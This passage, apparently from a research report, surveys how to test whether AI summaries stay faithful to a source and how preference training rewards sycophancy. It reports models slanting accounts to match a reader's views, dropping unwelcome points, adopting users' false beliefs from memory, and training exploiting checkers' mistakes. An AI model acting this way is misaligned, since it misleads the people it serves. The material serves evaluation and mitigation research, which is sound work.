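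*CREDENCE* (2026) sets four requirements for splitting a sentence into claims. Each claim should contain at most one thing to verify, the claims together should cover the whole sentence, everyone and everything the sentence names should appear in at least one claim, and no two claims should be near-copies. Near-copies can distort the score. An account with one true statement and one false one should score 50%, but it scores 75% if the splitter lists the true one three times in different words.

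For accounts of arguments, a fifth requirement is that each statement keeps its attribution and hedges. If the splitter turns "The transport office forecasts that traffic will fall by 15%" into "Traffic will fall by 15%", the checker will test a claim that isn't in the account.

Models are good at splitting simple factual text into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers on subjects such as biography. One claim misstated the answer it came from, and the model had missed three others. Another 13 of the extracted claims made no sense without their context, for example because they used "he" without naming the person. Arguments are probably harder to split than biographies because they contain conditions and concessions.

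The second step causes more trouble. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which a model accepts a whole statement because the evidence supports one part of it. Splitting the statement into smaller claims doesn't always help. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improved fact-checking a good deal when the checker had separate evidence for each smaller claim, but it could make the results worse when the evidence related only to the claim as a whole. This matters little for a newspaper column, which a checker can read in full every time, but it matters more for a book, where someone has to find the right page first.

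Even when done well, this check does not detect anything the account leaves out. An assistant could score 100% with the single sentence "The columnist accepts that some shops may lose trade in the first year."

### Counting what survives

In the reverse check, the grader lists the source's content units and calculates the share that the account conveys, which can be called retention. The account for the twelve-year-old kept five of the column's eight units, so its retention was 63%.

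Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, use essentially the same measure for answers based on several texts:

comprehensiveness = units covered ÷ (units covered + units missing)

One of their examples is a model that is given conflicting evidence and presents only one side. Each of its statements has support, so the answer passes the first check but fails the second.

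The researchers tried three ways to automate the count. The most thorough is to compare every statement in the answer with every unit in the source, and every unit with every other unit, in both directions. For an answer with six statements and a source with eight units, that makes 152 comparisons. Another is to turn the texts into questions, answer each question from the source and from the model's answer, and compare the results. The simplest is to give a model both texts and ask what is missing. This worked surprisingly well on texts where the researchers already knew what had been left out, but it was less robust and its results were harder to interpret.

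Raw retention treats every unit as equally important, but a summary is supposed to leave things out. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for checking summaries of hospital records, therefore checks separately whether each sentence in the record belongs in the summary and whether the summary covers it. The system learns which sentences belong from summaries that clinicians wrote. For the column, two or three careful readers could mark the units that any general account must keep, such as the exemption for disabled drivers. They should do this before they know who the account is for. Otherwise, a grader might decide that lost trade is unimportant because the reader supports the charge, and the measure would miss the slant it was meant to detect.

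Automated checkers also have trouble detecting omissions because an omission, unlike a false claim, leaves no sentence in the account to examine. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested this with 80 pairs of meeting summaries that were identical except that one left out a particular fact. The missing facts included 24 qualifications and 20 quantities. Each checker was scored by how often it rated a summary with an omission as more suspicious than one without, so guessing would score 0.5. The best checker that worked from the text alone scored 0.640. Several checkers were small or simplified versions of published ones, and a leading model of late 2026 might do much better.

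Karkehabadi and colleagues' own method changes the source instead. If the source says that nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well, they change this to two thirds and measure how much less probable a language model then finds the same summary:

Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens, which are words or parts of words. Δ should be large if the summary mentions the three quarters and near zero if it doesn't. When Δ was averaged over several alterations, the method scored between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on the model. But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also moved Δ. When the researchers corrected a simpler version of the method for this, its scores fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, so the method was partly detecting familiar words. This is a serious weakness for measuring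 accounts like the child's, which keep the content but change nearly all the words.

Support and retention need separate measures. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) built 370 summaries of political commentary whose quality they knew in advance. They took key points from one side's articles and mixed in points from the other side, or points they had reversed. Coverage was the share of the side's key points that a summary included, and faithfulness was the share of the summary's points that were among those key points. Measures that worked for one generally worked badly for the other. Ratings from a small model judge told to rate coverage correlated at 0.707 with true coverage but only 0.393 with true faithfulness. GAAR's judge also treated accuracy and completeness as separate criteria.

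### Human graders are lenient, and model judges have habits

Researchers usually test an automated checker by comparing its verdicts with people's. This assumes that people apply the standard for faithfulness, which is normally strict, so that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. But most collections of human verdicts contain only one label per summary, and nobody had tested directly whether the people who gave those labels followed this standard.

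*Averaging Bias*, by Zhang, Feng and Zhou, compares two ways of scoring summaries on four widely used collections. Five open models judged each sentence separately, and the researchers combined the verdicts either by a strict rule, which gives a summary the score of its worst sentence, or by averaging. A three-sentence summary with one wrong sentence scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under averaging. If human graders follow the strict rule, their labels should track the worst sentence more closely than the average.

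In two of the collections, the average score fitted the human labels better than the worst-sentence score, whichever model judged the sentences. In the other two, the average fitted better for three of the five models. The clearest result came from the largest collection, where the most accurate model's average had a correlation of 0.47 with the human labels, compared with 0.39 for its worst-sentence score.

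Errors by the judges could produce the same pattern, because one sentence wrongly judged unfaithful ruins a summary's worst-sentence score but barely changes its average. To rule this out, an annotator labelled 492 sentences by hand. The most accurate judge disagreed with the annotator on 10–14% of them, depending on the collection, and the least accurate on up to 29%. The researchers calculated that these rates were too low to explain the result.

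In the four collections, 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% of the summaries that people had passed contained at least one sentence that all five judges had flagged. An annotator reread a sample and found that 61 of the 78 sentences flagged by all five judges were unfaithful. So a checker that agrees closely with human labels may simply be lenient too. Asking people for a verdict on each sentence takes longer, but it makes unfaithful sentences harder to miss.

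Model judges can be biased and inconsistent. *MARO* (2026) summarises earlier research in which judges favoured answers because of their position or length and preferred their own output to that of other models. Their verdicts can also vary between identical calls, even at the lowest randomness setting. Testers can easily reduce some of these problems by swapping the order of two answers, hiding which model wrote them, and using judges from more than one company.

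A model judge can also do well on one measure and poorly on another. When Ri and colleagues had their judge rate faithfulness, its scores correlated with the true scores at 0.706, the highest of any method they tried. But a test for tailoring has to compare two accounts of one source, and the judge did poorly at this. When they used its scores to pick the more faithful of two summaries of the same article, it was right only 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. AlignScore, a smaller program built for checking consistency, was right 77.3% of the time.

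### One column, two readers and the same score

To measure dependence on the reader, a tester keeps the source and the request the same and changes only the reader profile. The test could run like this:

1. List the source's content units and mark each as favouring its case or limiting it.
2. Write one neutral request, such as "What does this column say?"
3. Prepare profiles for a supporter, an opponent and a reader whose profile has nothing to do with the subject, and include a run with no profile.
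4. Ask for several accounts for each reader, each in a new conversation.
5. Have graders score the accounts without knowing who they were for.
6. Compare the difference between readers with the differences between repeated accounts for the same reader.

The following two accounts of the column are an invented illustration. They are a little fuller than the ones the supporter and the shopkeeper got at the start. The supporter gets this:

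> The columnist wants the city to charge cars that enter the centre. Journeys would be shorter, buses would get more money and the air might be cleaner. The transport office forecasts 15% less traffic.

The shopkeeper gets this:

> The columnist wants the city to charge cars that enter the centre, except those of disabled drivers, to raise money for buses. The air might be cleaner, though that is uncertain. Some shops may lose trade in the first year.

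The supporter hears nothing about shops or the exemption, and the shopkeeper hears nothing about journeys or the forecast.

| | Supporter | Shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Statements the column supports | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Content units kept | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Favourable units kept | 5 of 5 (1.00) | 3 of 5 (0.60) |
| Limiting units kept | 1 of 3 (0.33) | 3 of 3 (1.00) |
| Favourable minus limiting | +0.67 | −0.40 |

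The two standard scores are identical, so a developer who looked only at those would miss that the assistant treated the two readers differently. In the last row, the gap between the readers is 0.67 − (−0.40) = 1.07, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 2.

An account that keeps everything and one that keeps nothing both score 0 on the last row, so the balance is only informative alongside retention. The gap can also be 0 when both accounts are slanted the same way. For example, if both readers got the shopkeeper's account, both would have a lopsided idea of the column. The accounts written without a profile help reveal this shared slant, because they show how far the assistant leans before it knows anything about the reader.

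### How much would change anyway?

The gap of 1.07 could be due to chance, because assistants rarely write the same account twice. There are only three limiting units, so leaving one out by chance moves the balance by 0.33. If repeated accounts for the supporter score between +0.33 and +0.67, the shopkeeper's −0.40 is well outside that range. If their scores run from −0.40 to +0.67, the assistant may be ignoring the profile.

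Researchers in other fields have found a lot of this noise. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) reports that across word-for-word repeats of the same request, the sets of recommended brands overlapped by only 0.50 to 0.61, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap between different personas was lower, at 0.22 to 0.35, so the persona did make a difference, but a tester who had never repeated a request would have greatly overestimated its effect.

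Results from long conversations are noisy too. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) ran 148 simulated conversations twice with identical settings and got the same verdict on the model 79.1% of the time. Most of the variation came from the conversations, and replacing the model that played the user added only about six percentage points of disagreement. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) concludes from this kind of variation that if changing a patient's apparent race or sex alters no more decisions than rerunning the same case does, the altered decisions can't be attributed to race or sex.

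Shuffling the scores is a simple way to make the comparison exact. The tester pools both readers' scores, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and counts how often the groups differ as much as the real ones did. *Identity or Prompt Noise?* (2026) used 1,000 such shuffles to test whether giving a model an irrelevant persona changed the code it wrote. For the column, five accounts per reader would be enough for a basic test. There are 252 ways to divide ten scores into two groups of five. If the supporter's scores are all higher than the shopkeeper's, only two of those divisions put the groups that far apart, so chance would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. With three accounts per reader, there are only 20 divisions, so the figure can't fall below 10%.

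A tester needs many sources, not just one column, and should compare the two readers on each source before averaging, since some texts are easier to summarise evenly than others. Describing each kind of reader in at least two ways also helps. The audit of pain management used two names for each group so that the effect of one unusual name wouldn't be mistaken for the effect of race. Similarly, an assistant might react to the word "shopkeeper" rather than to the reader's opposition to the charge.

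Unit counts can't detect loaded wording, because "Even the columnist admits that some shops may lose trade" contains the same unit as "Some shops may lose trade". Jain and colleagues addressed this by having students rate how closely answers matched their own politics, but such a rating compares the answer with the reader, not the source. A tester could instead show graders two accounts with the same units and ask which one the assistant wrote for the supporter. If they are right much more than half the time, the wording reveals the intended reader.

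### Anthropic's paired prompts

The best-known paired test of political bias changes the request and not the reader. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, almost all from US politics. The two prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of help from opposite sides, for example with an essay for and an essay against a policy. The nine types of task also include stories, jokes and analyses of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

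- **Even-handedness:** whether the model helped both sides with similar depth, effort and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledged the other side, for example with a sentence beginning "However".
- **Refusals:** whether the model declined to help.

In November 2025, the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic treats the top four as equal, which is sensible because results vary slightly between runs. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of answers, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 35%, Grok 4 with 34% and Llama 4 with 31%. Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus and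 3% for Sonnet, while Grok almost never refused.

Because grading its own model with its own model invites suspicion, Anthropic also tried other graders. On individual pairs, Sonnet's verdicts on even-handedness matched Claude Opus 4.1's 94% of the time and GPT-5's 92%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. The agreement between models makes simple favouritism less likely, but it doesn't prove their verdicts right, since they may share the same blind spots.

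Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, and its even-handedness scores differed most from Claude's for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer did what the user asked and the other said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed about it. Claude's stricter grading seems right, because a user who asked for an argument and got a remark about complexity didn't get equal help.

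Even a perfect score would not be evidence of fidelity, because the prompts ask for arguments on a topic, so in general there is no source to compare the answers with. A model could pass by writing two equally long, fluent and well-organised essays that each attribute to their side reasons hardly anyone on that side holds. A model could also fail because its summaries are faithful. If one column offers four reasons and an official forecast while a column on the other side offers one anecdote, accurate summaries will differ in depth and strength of evidence. The measure of opposing perspectives would be misleading for summaries, since a "however" that the columnist never wrote is an addition to the column.

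People arguing about politics also seldom write as calmly as the test prompts are worded. They make accusations, use loaded terms, and come back angrier when they don't like the answer. Anthropic included different ways that users with different politics might ask for help, but it acknowledges that the test covers only one reply to one short prompt. A model could treat the two sides equally in its first answer and give way to one of them by the fifth. The simulated arguments in the study of pandering suggest this is a real risk, although the simulated users were more insistent than most people.

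### OpenAI's test of its own rules

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI measures whether its models follow the Model Spec. The test has 596 short conversations covering 225 specific points in the document, and each conversation has a note on what following the rule would mean in that case. In one, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the model fails if it writes three when a user asks for them.

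GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer passes if its median score is 6 or 7. Using the median guards against a single odd grade, but not against a mistake the grader makes every time. GPT-4o passed 72% of the cases, GPT-5 Instant 82%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe advise against reading much into the absolute pass rates, because the cases aren't weighted by importance or frequency.

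The test has fewer than three conversations for each point, so it gives only a rough idea of how well a model follows any particular rule, such as changing only what the user asked to change. The conversations are also simple and everyday, and none try to trick the model. Because the Spec has no rule about what a summary must keep, the test can't check for that.

### Asking whether a side would recognise itself

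PoliSum comes closer to measuring fidelity to a political view. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, built this benchmark from 907 topics covered by The Flip Side, which publishes commentary from the American left and right with a short summary of each side. The model gets a mix of about ten passages from both sides and has to summarize each side's argument in one sentence.

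Deas and McKeown divide the description of a view into five parts. Their example is "The right generally praises McConnell, arguing that he effectively advanced conservative priorities." The object is McConnell, the stance is favourable, and the intensity is in "praises", which is stronger than "supports". "Generally" gives the degree of consensus, and the rest of the sentence gives the reasoning. An account of a single column doesn't need the degree of consensus, but the other four parts would all be useful. A count of content units misses intensity in particular.

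Six political science students rated summaries of 40 left-wing and 40 right-wing views. They rated GPT-4o's summaries higher than the human-written ones on all five parts, most clearly on reasoning, where GPT-4o's averaged 2.9 and the human-written ones averaged 1.8. GPT-4o's summaries were about twice as long, which gave them more room for reasons.

The automatic measures that Deas and McKeown built for stance, object and intensity barely correlated with the students' ratings (between −0.10 and 0.09). Some existing measures may also have a political bias. For most of the models tested, two measures of coverage gave higher scores to summaries of left-wing views, while two measures of faithfulness gave higher scores to summaries of right-wing views. Grading with such measures could show a gap between two readers where none exists, or miss a real one.

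Another approach is to ask people who hold a view whether an account of it is accurate. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, although fidelity was not their main subject. They asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to write a few sentences about a political issue that mattered to them. GPT-4.1 reduced each answer to one sentence beginning "I believe". Participants then said whether the sentence represented their view and could rewrite it if it didn't.

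This is a good check against misstatement, because writers know best what they meant, but a weaker one against omission. The researchers had told GPT-4.1 to express only one idea and to ignore the rest of the argument if necessary. Someone who supported a tariff for only five years might approve "I believe we should have tariffs" without noticing that the time limit was missing. Also asking "What important point is missing?" would help.

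In the same experiment, each participant talked with a chatbot that spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them, then rated how accurately it had represented that party's views. The average rating was above the midpoint when the chatbot took the side people expected, and below it when a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them or one from the other party agreed. The participants may have been right, since the researchers assigned the chatbot's position without regard to what most of the party thought. But Kim and colleagues also suggest that people may have dismissed a position as inaccurate because it clashed with their expectations. If so, a group would rate an accurate account of an unusual member poorly and a stereotype highly. When a text makes an unusual argument, its author or someone who has just read it should grade the account.

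### A sound set of tests

No single test covers everything that can go wrong in an account, so a developer would need several.

| Test | What it would catch |
|---|---|
| Check each statement against the source, with its attribution and hedges | Invented claims, wrong attributions, overstatement |
| Count the content units kept, with a list of those that any general account must keep | A missing exemption, or a benefit without its doubt |
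| Give the same source and request to readers with opposite views | Omissions that suit the reader |
| Have graders guess which reader an account was for | Loaded wording around the same units |
| Repeat the whole test with a source that argues the other side | A model's own lean, which could pass for tailoring |
| Ask for the account after a long and heated conversation | Fairness that doesn't survive pressure |
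| Ask people who read only the account what the author thinks, and how strongly | True sentences that leave a false impression |

The sources should include scientific papers, essays and religious texts as well as political columns, and some should be too recent to be in the models' training data. Fifty sources, each with five accounts for each of three reader profiles and five with no profile, would make 1,000 accounts. Model judges could grade them all, and people could recheck a few hundred of them sentence by sentence.

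The graders also need to be tested. The developer can slip in accounts with faults it has planted, as Ri and colleagues did. One account might omit the exemption, and another might change "may lose trade" to "will lose trade". If the graders miss a third of these faults, the developer knows roughly how much to distrust a good result.

Results for fidelity and for dependence on the reader should be reported separately. If an assistant supported 99% of its statements but kept the doubt about air quality only for readers who oppose the charge, its average score would still be excellent. The human graders passed summaries with errors because they averaged.

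## Why does training reward pleasing the reader, and how could it reward fidelity?

Suppose the supporter of the charge on cars gives a thumbs-up to an account that leaves out the risk to shops. The supporter hasn't read the column, so the account looks complete, and mentioning the lost trade would only have made it less welcome. A rater may notice an invented claim because it sounds odd, but a rater who hasn't read the source has no similar clue that something is missing. A model trained on enough ratings like this one learns that leaving out unwelcome points doesn't lower its ratings and sometimes raises them.

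Raters do better when they have the source in front of them, a clear standard and regular checks, as in the experiment by Stiennon and colleagues. This takes more time and money than collecting users' ratings, which are nearly free.

### What people reward

People rate answers higher when the answers take their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 804 people imagine themselves in a quarrel and read an AI answer that told them they were either right or wrong. Another 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both experiments, participants rated the agreeable answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use the AI again. Those who got agreeable answers mentioned the AI's objectivity about as often as those who didn't.

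The live experiment may exaggerate the appeal of agreement, because its other chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, which few people would enjoy. But the agreeable AI mentioned the other person in the quarrel, and that person's point of view, less often. This matters for accounts of a source because the other person, like the columnist, wasn't there to object.

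A satisfied rater may also be badly informed. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had people play a game about guessing a number rule. An ordinary chatbot made players more confident, but only 5.9% of them found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the examples didn't depend on the player's guess.

### How a small preference grows in training

Sharma and colleagues had found by 2023 that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training turns such a preference into behaviour. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.) In an idealised version, training changes the probability of each answer y to a prompt x like this:

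π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) × e^(β·r(x, y))

Here r is the reward model's score and β sets how strongly training favors higher scores. Suppose that before training, a model is equally likely to write a full account of the column and a pleasing one, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 1.5. If β is 2, training makes the pleasing account e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7, times as likely as the full one, so the model writes it 73% of the time.

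The shift is largest when the model was undecided and small when it was sure of a fact, so it is probably large when the model is choosing which points to drop from a summary. Balanced data doesn't solve the problem. If supporters and shopkeepers each reward accounts that suit them, the model can learn to agree with whoever is asking.

To see how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions where the user had suggested or defended a wrong answer. For each question, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers then made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest, as the theory predicts. The researchers suspect that the bias is worst when the person who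 wrote the prompt rates the answer, as with a thumbs-up button, but they haven't tested this.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at people's choices directly and found a weaker bias. In three public preference datasets, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

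The margin depended heavily on who the raters were. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which collected diverse values from raters in five countries. A developer can therefore reduce the problem by choosing raters and instructions carefully. But the study graded only conversations in which the user made a claim. A question like "What does this column say?" contains no claim, so these figures don't measure how raters treat an omission that pleases the user.

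Model judges can introduce the same bias through their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Small models trained on such instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on instructions that favoured the opposite values. The gap is modest, and the researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to produce it. Among values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

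### When memory keeps only the user's side

An assistant can also pick up a slant after training, from its memory. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief and an assistant replied. They passed each conversation to one of three commercial memory systems, then asked a model a question on the same subject. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any history.

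| What the model received | Science questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The full conversation did little harm, partly because it included the assistant's replies. The memory systems tended to reduce it to short notes about what the user had said. With Mem0, the model adopted the user's mistake on a moral question about as often when the assistant had criticised it (42.1%) as when the assistant had supported it (43.7%). The rate fell to 6.9% if the user accepted the criticism.

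Something similar could happen with the column. The shopkeeper complains that the columnist doesn't care about shops, and the assistant points out that the column mentions lost trade. If the assistant's memory stores only the complaint, the assistant may start from the shopkeeper's version the next time they discuss the columnist.

Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies on Mem0, whose rate on moral questions in this test was 41.0%. A warning that memories might contain misconceptions reduced it to 26.5%. Having Mem0 process the assistant's replies too reduced it to 20.3%, and replacing the notes with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation reduced it to 12.8%. In a separate test of memory for long conversations, the warning lowered accuracy by one point, while the other two each raised it by about two.

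Neither of the better remedies is ready for use. The researchers labelled the assistant's replies as the user's to get them into Mem0, so the notes often recorded a mistake and its correction as one person's conflicting opinions. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old. The researchers recommend that a memory system store both positions and record who held each. They didn't test the memory features built into ChatGPT or Claude.

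### A rival explanation

All of this suggests that models slant their answers because training rewarded them for pleasing users. But Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that the user's approval matters less than it seems, because models tend to adopt claims in their context whether or not they come from the user.

Researchers tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, adding a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

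Their results cover factual questions with a right answer. For accounts of a text, four changes to the prompt could help separate the two explanations.

| Change to the prompt | If approval drives the slant | If models adopt claims in context | Related evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger holds the shopkeeper's opinion | The slant mostly disappears | The slant remains | Models followed a neutral third party's false claim, but less often than the user's |
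| Only an independent grader will see the answer | The slant shrinks | The slant remains | The user's false claim had about the same effect |
| A reliable source contradicts the user | The answer follows the user | The answer follows the source | Models that changed their answer mostly followed the source |
| The reader runs a shop but gives no opinion | The slant remains | There is little slant | Descriptions alone shifted the political comments that Fu and colleagues studied |

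The last row is the hardest for the rival account to explain, because "runs a shop" contains no claim about the charge. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad don't claim to explain everything people call sycophancy, and they found no consistent evidence that flattery or excessive validation shares a mechanism with agreement about facts.

The grader experiment doesn't rule out training as a cause either, because a habit learned from users' approval could persist when no user is watching. Running the source comparison on the same model before and after preference training would help. If training increased deference to users much more than deference to other sources, approval would be the more likely cause.

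The dispute matters in practice because a model that defers less to users may also defer less to credible sources. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also accepted the same suggestion from a credible source far less often (27% against 98%). These figures include questions where the suggestion was right. The researchers then zeroed out 1,000 weights that supported deference to users in two small open models. This reduced sycophancy, but the models also accepted fewer good corrections from reliable sources.

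A model that resists every claim in its context could be worse at explaining texts. To report the 1903 editorial faithfully, it has to convey a forecast it has good reason to reject. Reporting a claim is different from accepting it, so the damage may be small, but anyone who trains a model against sycophancy should check whether it still explains texts well.

### A weighted reward or a threshold

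Whatever the cause, developers can change what training rewards. The simplest way is to combine a score for readers' preferences with a score for fidelity. Suppose two drafts score as follows, with weights of 0.7 for preference and 0.3 for fidelity:

| | Preference | Fidelity | Weighted total | Passes a fidelity threshold of 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.840 | No |
| Draft B | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.775 | Yes |

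Draft A has the higher weighted total, although it is much less faithful. If the developer sets a minimum fidelity score instead, only draft B qualifies, however much readers like draft A. Reducing the weight on preference to below about 0.56 would also make B win, but under any fixed weights, higher preference can still offset lower fidelity. With weights of 0.7 on preference and 0.3 on fidelity, an extra 0.1 of preference makes up for a loss of 0.23 in fidelity.

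A threshold has problems too. Early in training, every draft might fail, leaving the model with nothing to learn from. A draft that passes with a score of 0.91 also gets as much credit for fidelity as one that scores 0.99. A developer could address both problems by starting with a low threshold, raising it as the model improves, and giving a small bonus for fidelity above it.

What the fidelity score covers matters more. A threshold based only on whether the source supports each claim would pass the accounts written for the supporter and the shopkeeper, so the developer needs an equally strict requirement that accounts include essential content, such as the exemption for disabled drivers.

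Training also tends to find a checker's mistakes, so a checker that makes few mistakes on ordinary text can still do badly in training. Suppose the checker wrongly passes one slanted draft in ten, and the model produces eight slanted drafts for a reader who likes them. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, and that draft may then score highest on reader preference.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose a penalty on agreement instead. When a user holds a false belief, it subtracts λ from the score of any answer that endorses the belief:

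λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β·r) over the agreeing answers the model gives before this training, and m₀ is the average over its other answers. This is the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement. If we treat the congenial account in the earlier example as the agreeing answer, λ is 0.5, which exactly removes that account's advantage.

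The penalty doesn't reduce any slant the model had before training, and it requires a program that can recognise agreement. The researchers note that agreement is hard to recognise when the model conveys a stance through selective framing. For example, an account of the column that is framed to please the reader never states agreement with them.

### Rewarding what the source entails

A source entails a statement if a reader who understands the source would conclude that the statement follows from it. A program can estimate the probability of entailment for each statement in an account of the source, and developers can use those estimates as a reward in training. Researchers trained summarising models this way years before ChatGPT. Many developers now use a large model to make much the same judgement.

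Entailment suits the task because it doesn't depend on whether the source is right. An accurate report of the 1903 forecast would earn the reward, as would "The transport office forecasts 15% less traffic", but not "Traffic will fall by 15%".

The reward also depends on how the developer combines the scores for individual statements. With an average, one invented statement barely lowers the reward for a long account, whereas using the lowest score gives the model a strong incentive to remove it.

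On its own, this reward encourages short, safe accounts. The developer therefore also needs to reward entailment in the other direction, by checking whether the account entails each point it must keep.

### PERPL: learning preferences among audited texts

Wen and colleagues combined a fidelity check with readers' preferences in PERPL, the method behind their model for rewriting fact-checks. It works in six steps:

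1. GPT-5.6-Sol writes four versions of each fact-check. One gives the verdict and the shortest sufficient support, one is organised around the evidence, one explains the reasoning, and one uses plain language.
2. GPT-5.6-Luna checks that each version preserves the verdict, makes only supported claims and doesn't overstate the evidence. It also checks that the styles really differ. After two rounds of revision, the researchers discard any fact-check that still has a failing version.
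3. Qwen3.8-27B plays readers with different profiles and picks a version for each. It sees the versions in four orders, and its choice counts only if it picks the same one at least three times. The winner must also beat the original fact-check.
4. The researchers look for pairs of readers who disagree. For example, one prefers the plain version to the one organised around evidence, and the other prefers the reverse.
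5. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, learns to imitate the chosen versions and then trains on the disagreements.
6. The small model writes new versions for each reader. Those that pass the fidelity check compete in pairs, and the model trains on the results.

Without the disagreements in step 4, a well-written version might win with every reader, and the model would then learn about good writing but not about individual readers. When two readers disagree, each text wins once and loses once, so its general quality cancels out.

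The main formula measures how well the small model has learned a preference:

loss = −log σ(β[Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻)])

The reader preferred y⁺ to y⁻. Δ is the average log-probability per token that the model now assigns to a text, minus the average that a frozen copy from the start of that stage assigns to it. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference between Δ(y⁺) and Δ(y⁻) counts. At the start, both values of Δ are 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 1 and training raises Δ(y⁺) to 1 and lowers Δ(y⁻) to −1, the loss falls to about 0.13. An extra term rewards making y⁺ more probable, because training could otherwise reduce the loss by making both texts less probable, as long as y⁻ fell further.

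Nothing in this formula measures fidelity. PERPL applies a fidelity threshold to the training texts, but no auditor checks what the finished model writes.

The results were good for such a small model. Three model judges, voting by majority, passed 95.8% of its rewrites as faithful, compared with 74.0% for the same model without the training. On average, 86.2% of its rewrites both passed and beat the original with the simulated reader, compared with 85.1% for GPT-6 Astra. The model also learned to distinguish readers. A rewrite for the intended reader beat one for a randomly chosen reader in 74.7% of comparisons with a clear winner.

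Most of the gain in fidelity seems to have come from imitating the audited texts. When GPT-5.6-Luna alone judged fidelity, the pass rate was 94.9% after imitation, 95.4% after training on the disagreements and 93.3% after the final step. Four simpler versions of the final step lowered the pass rate to between 86% and 89%, even though they also used audited rewrites. So filtering the training texts doesn't guarantee that the model will write faithfully afterward.

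The readers and the auditors were models too. Wen and colleagues plan to collect preferences from real people. The writer and the auditor both came from OpenAI, so they could share blind spots, although judges from other companies took part in the final evaluation.

Using PERPL on the column would be riskier, because a column has no agreed verdict to keep the versions consistent. If the profiles included opinions about the charge, the supporter and the shopkeeper would each prefer the account slanted their way, and both accounts might pass a check for unsupported claims. The readers' disagreement would then look ideal for training, and the model would learn to slant. To prevent this, a developer could leave opinions out of the profiles and have the auditor check that each account includes the essential points.

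### Training for the same answer with and without the opinion

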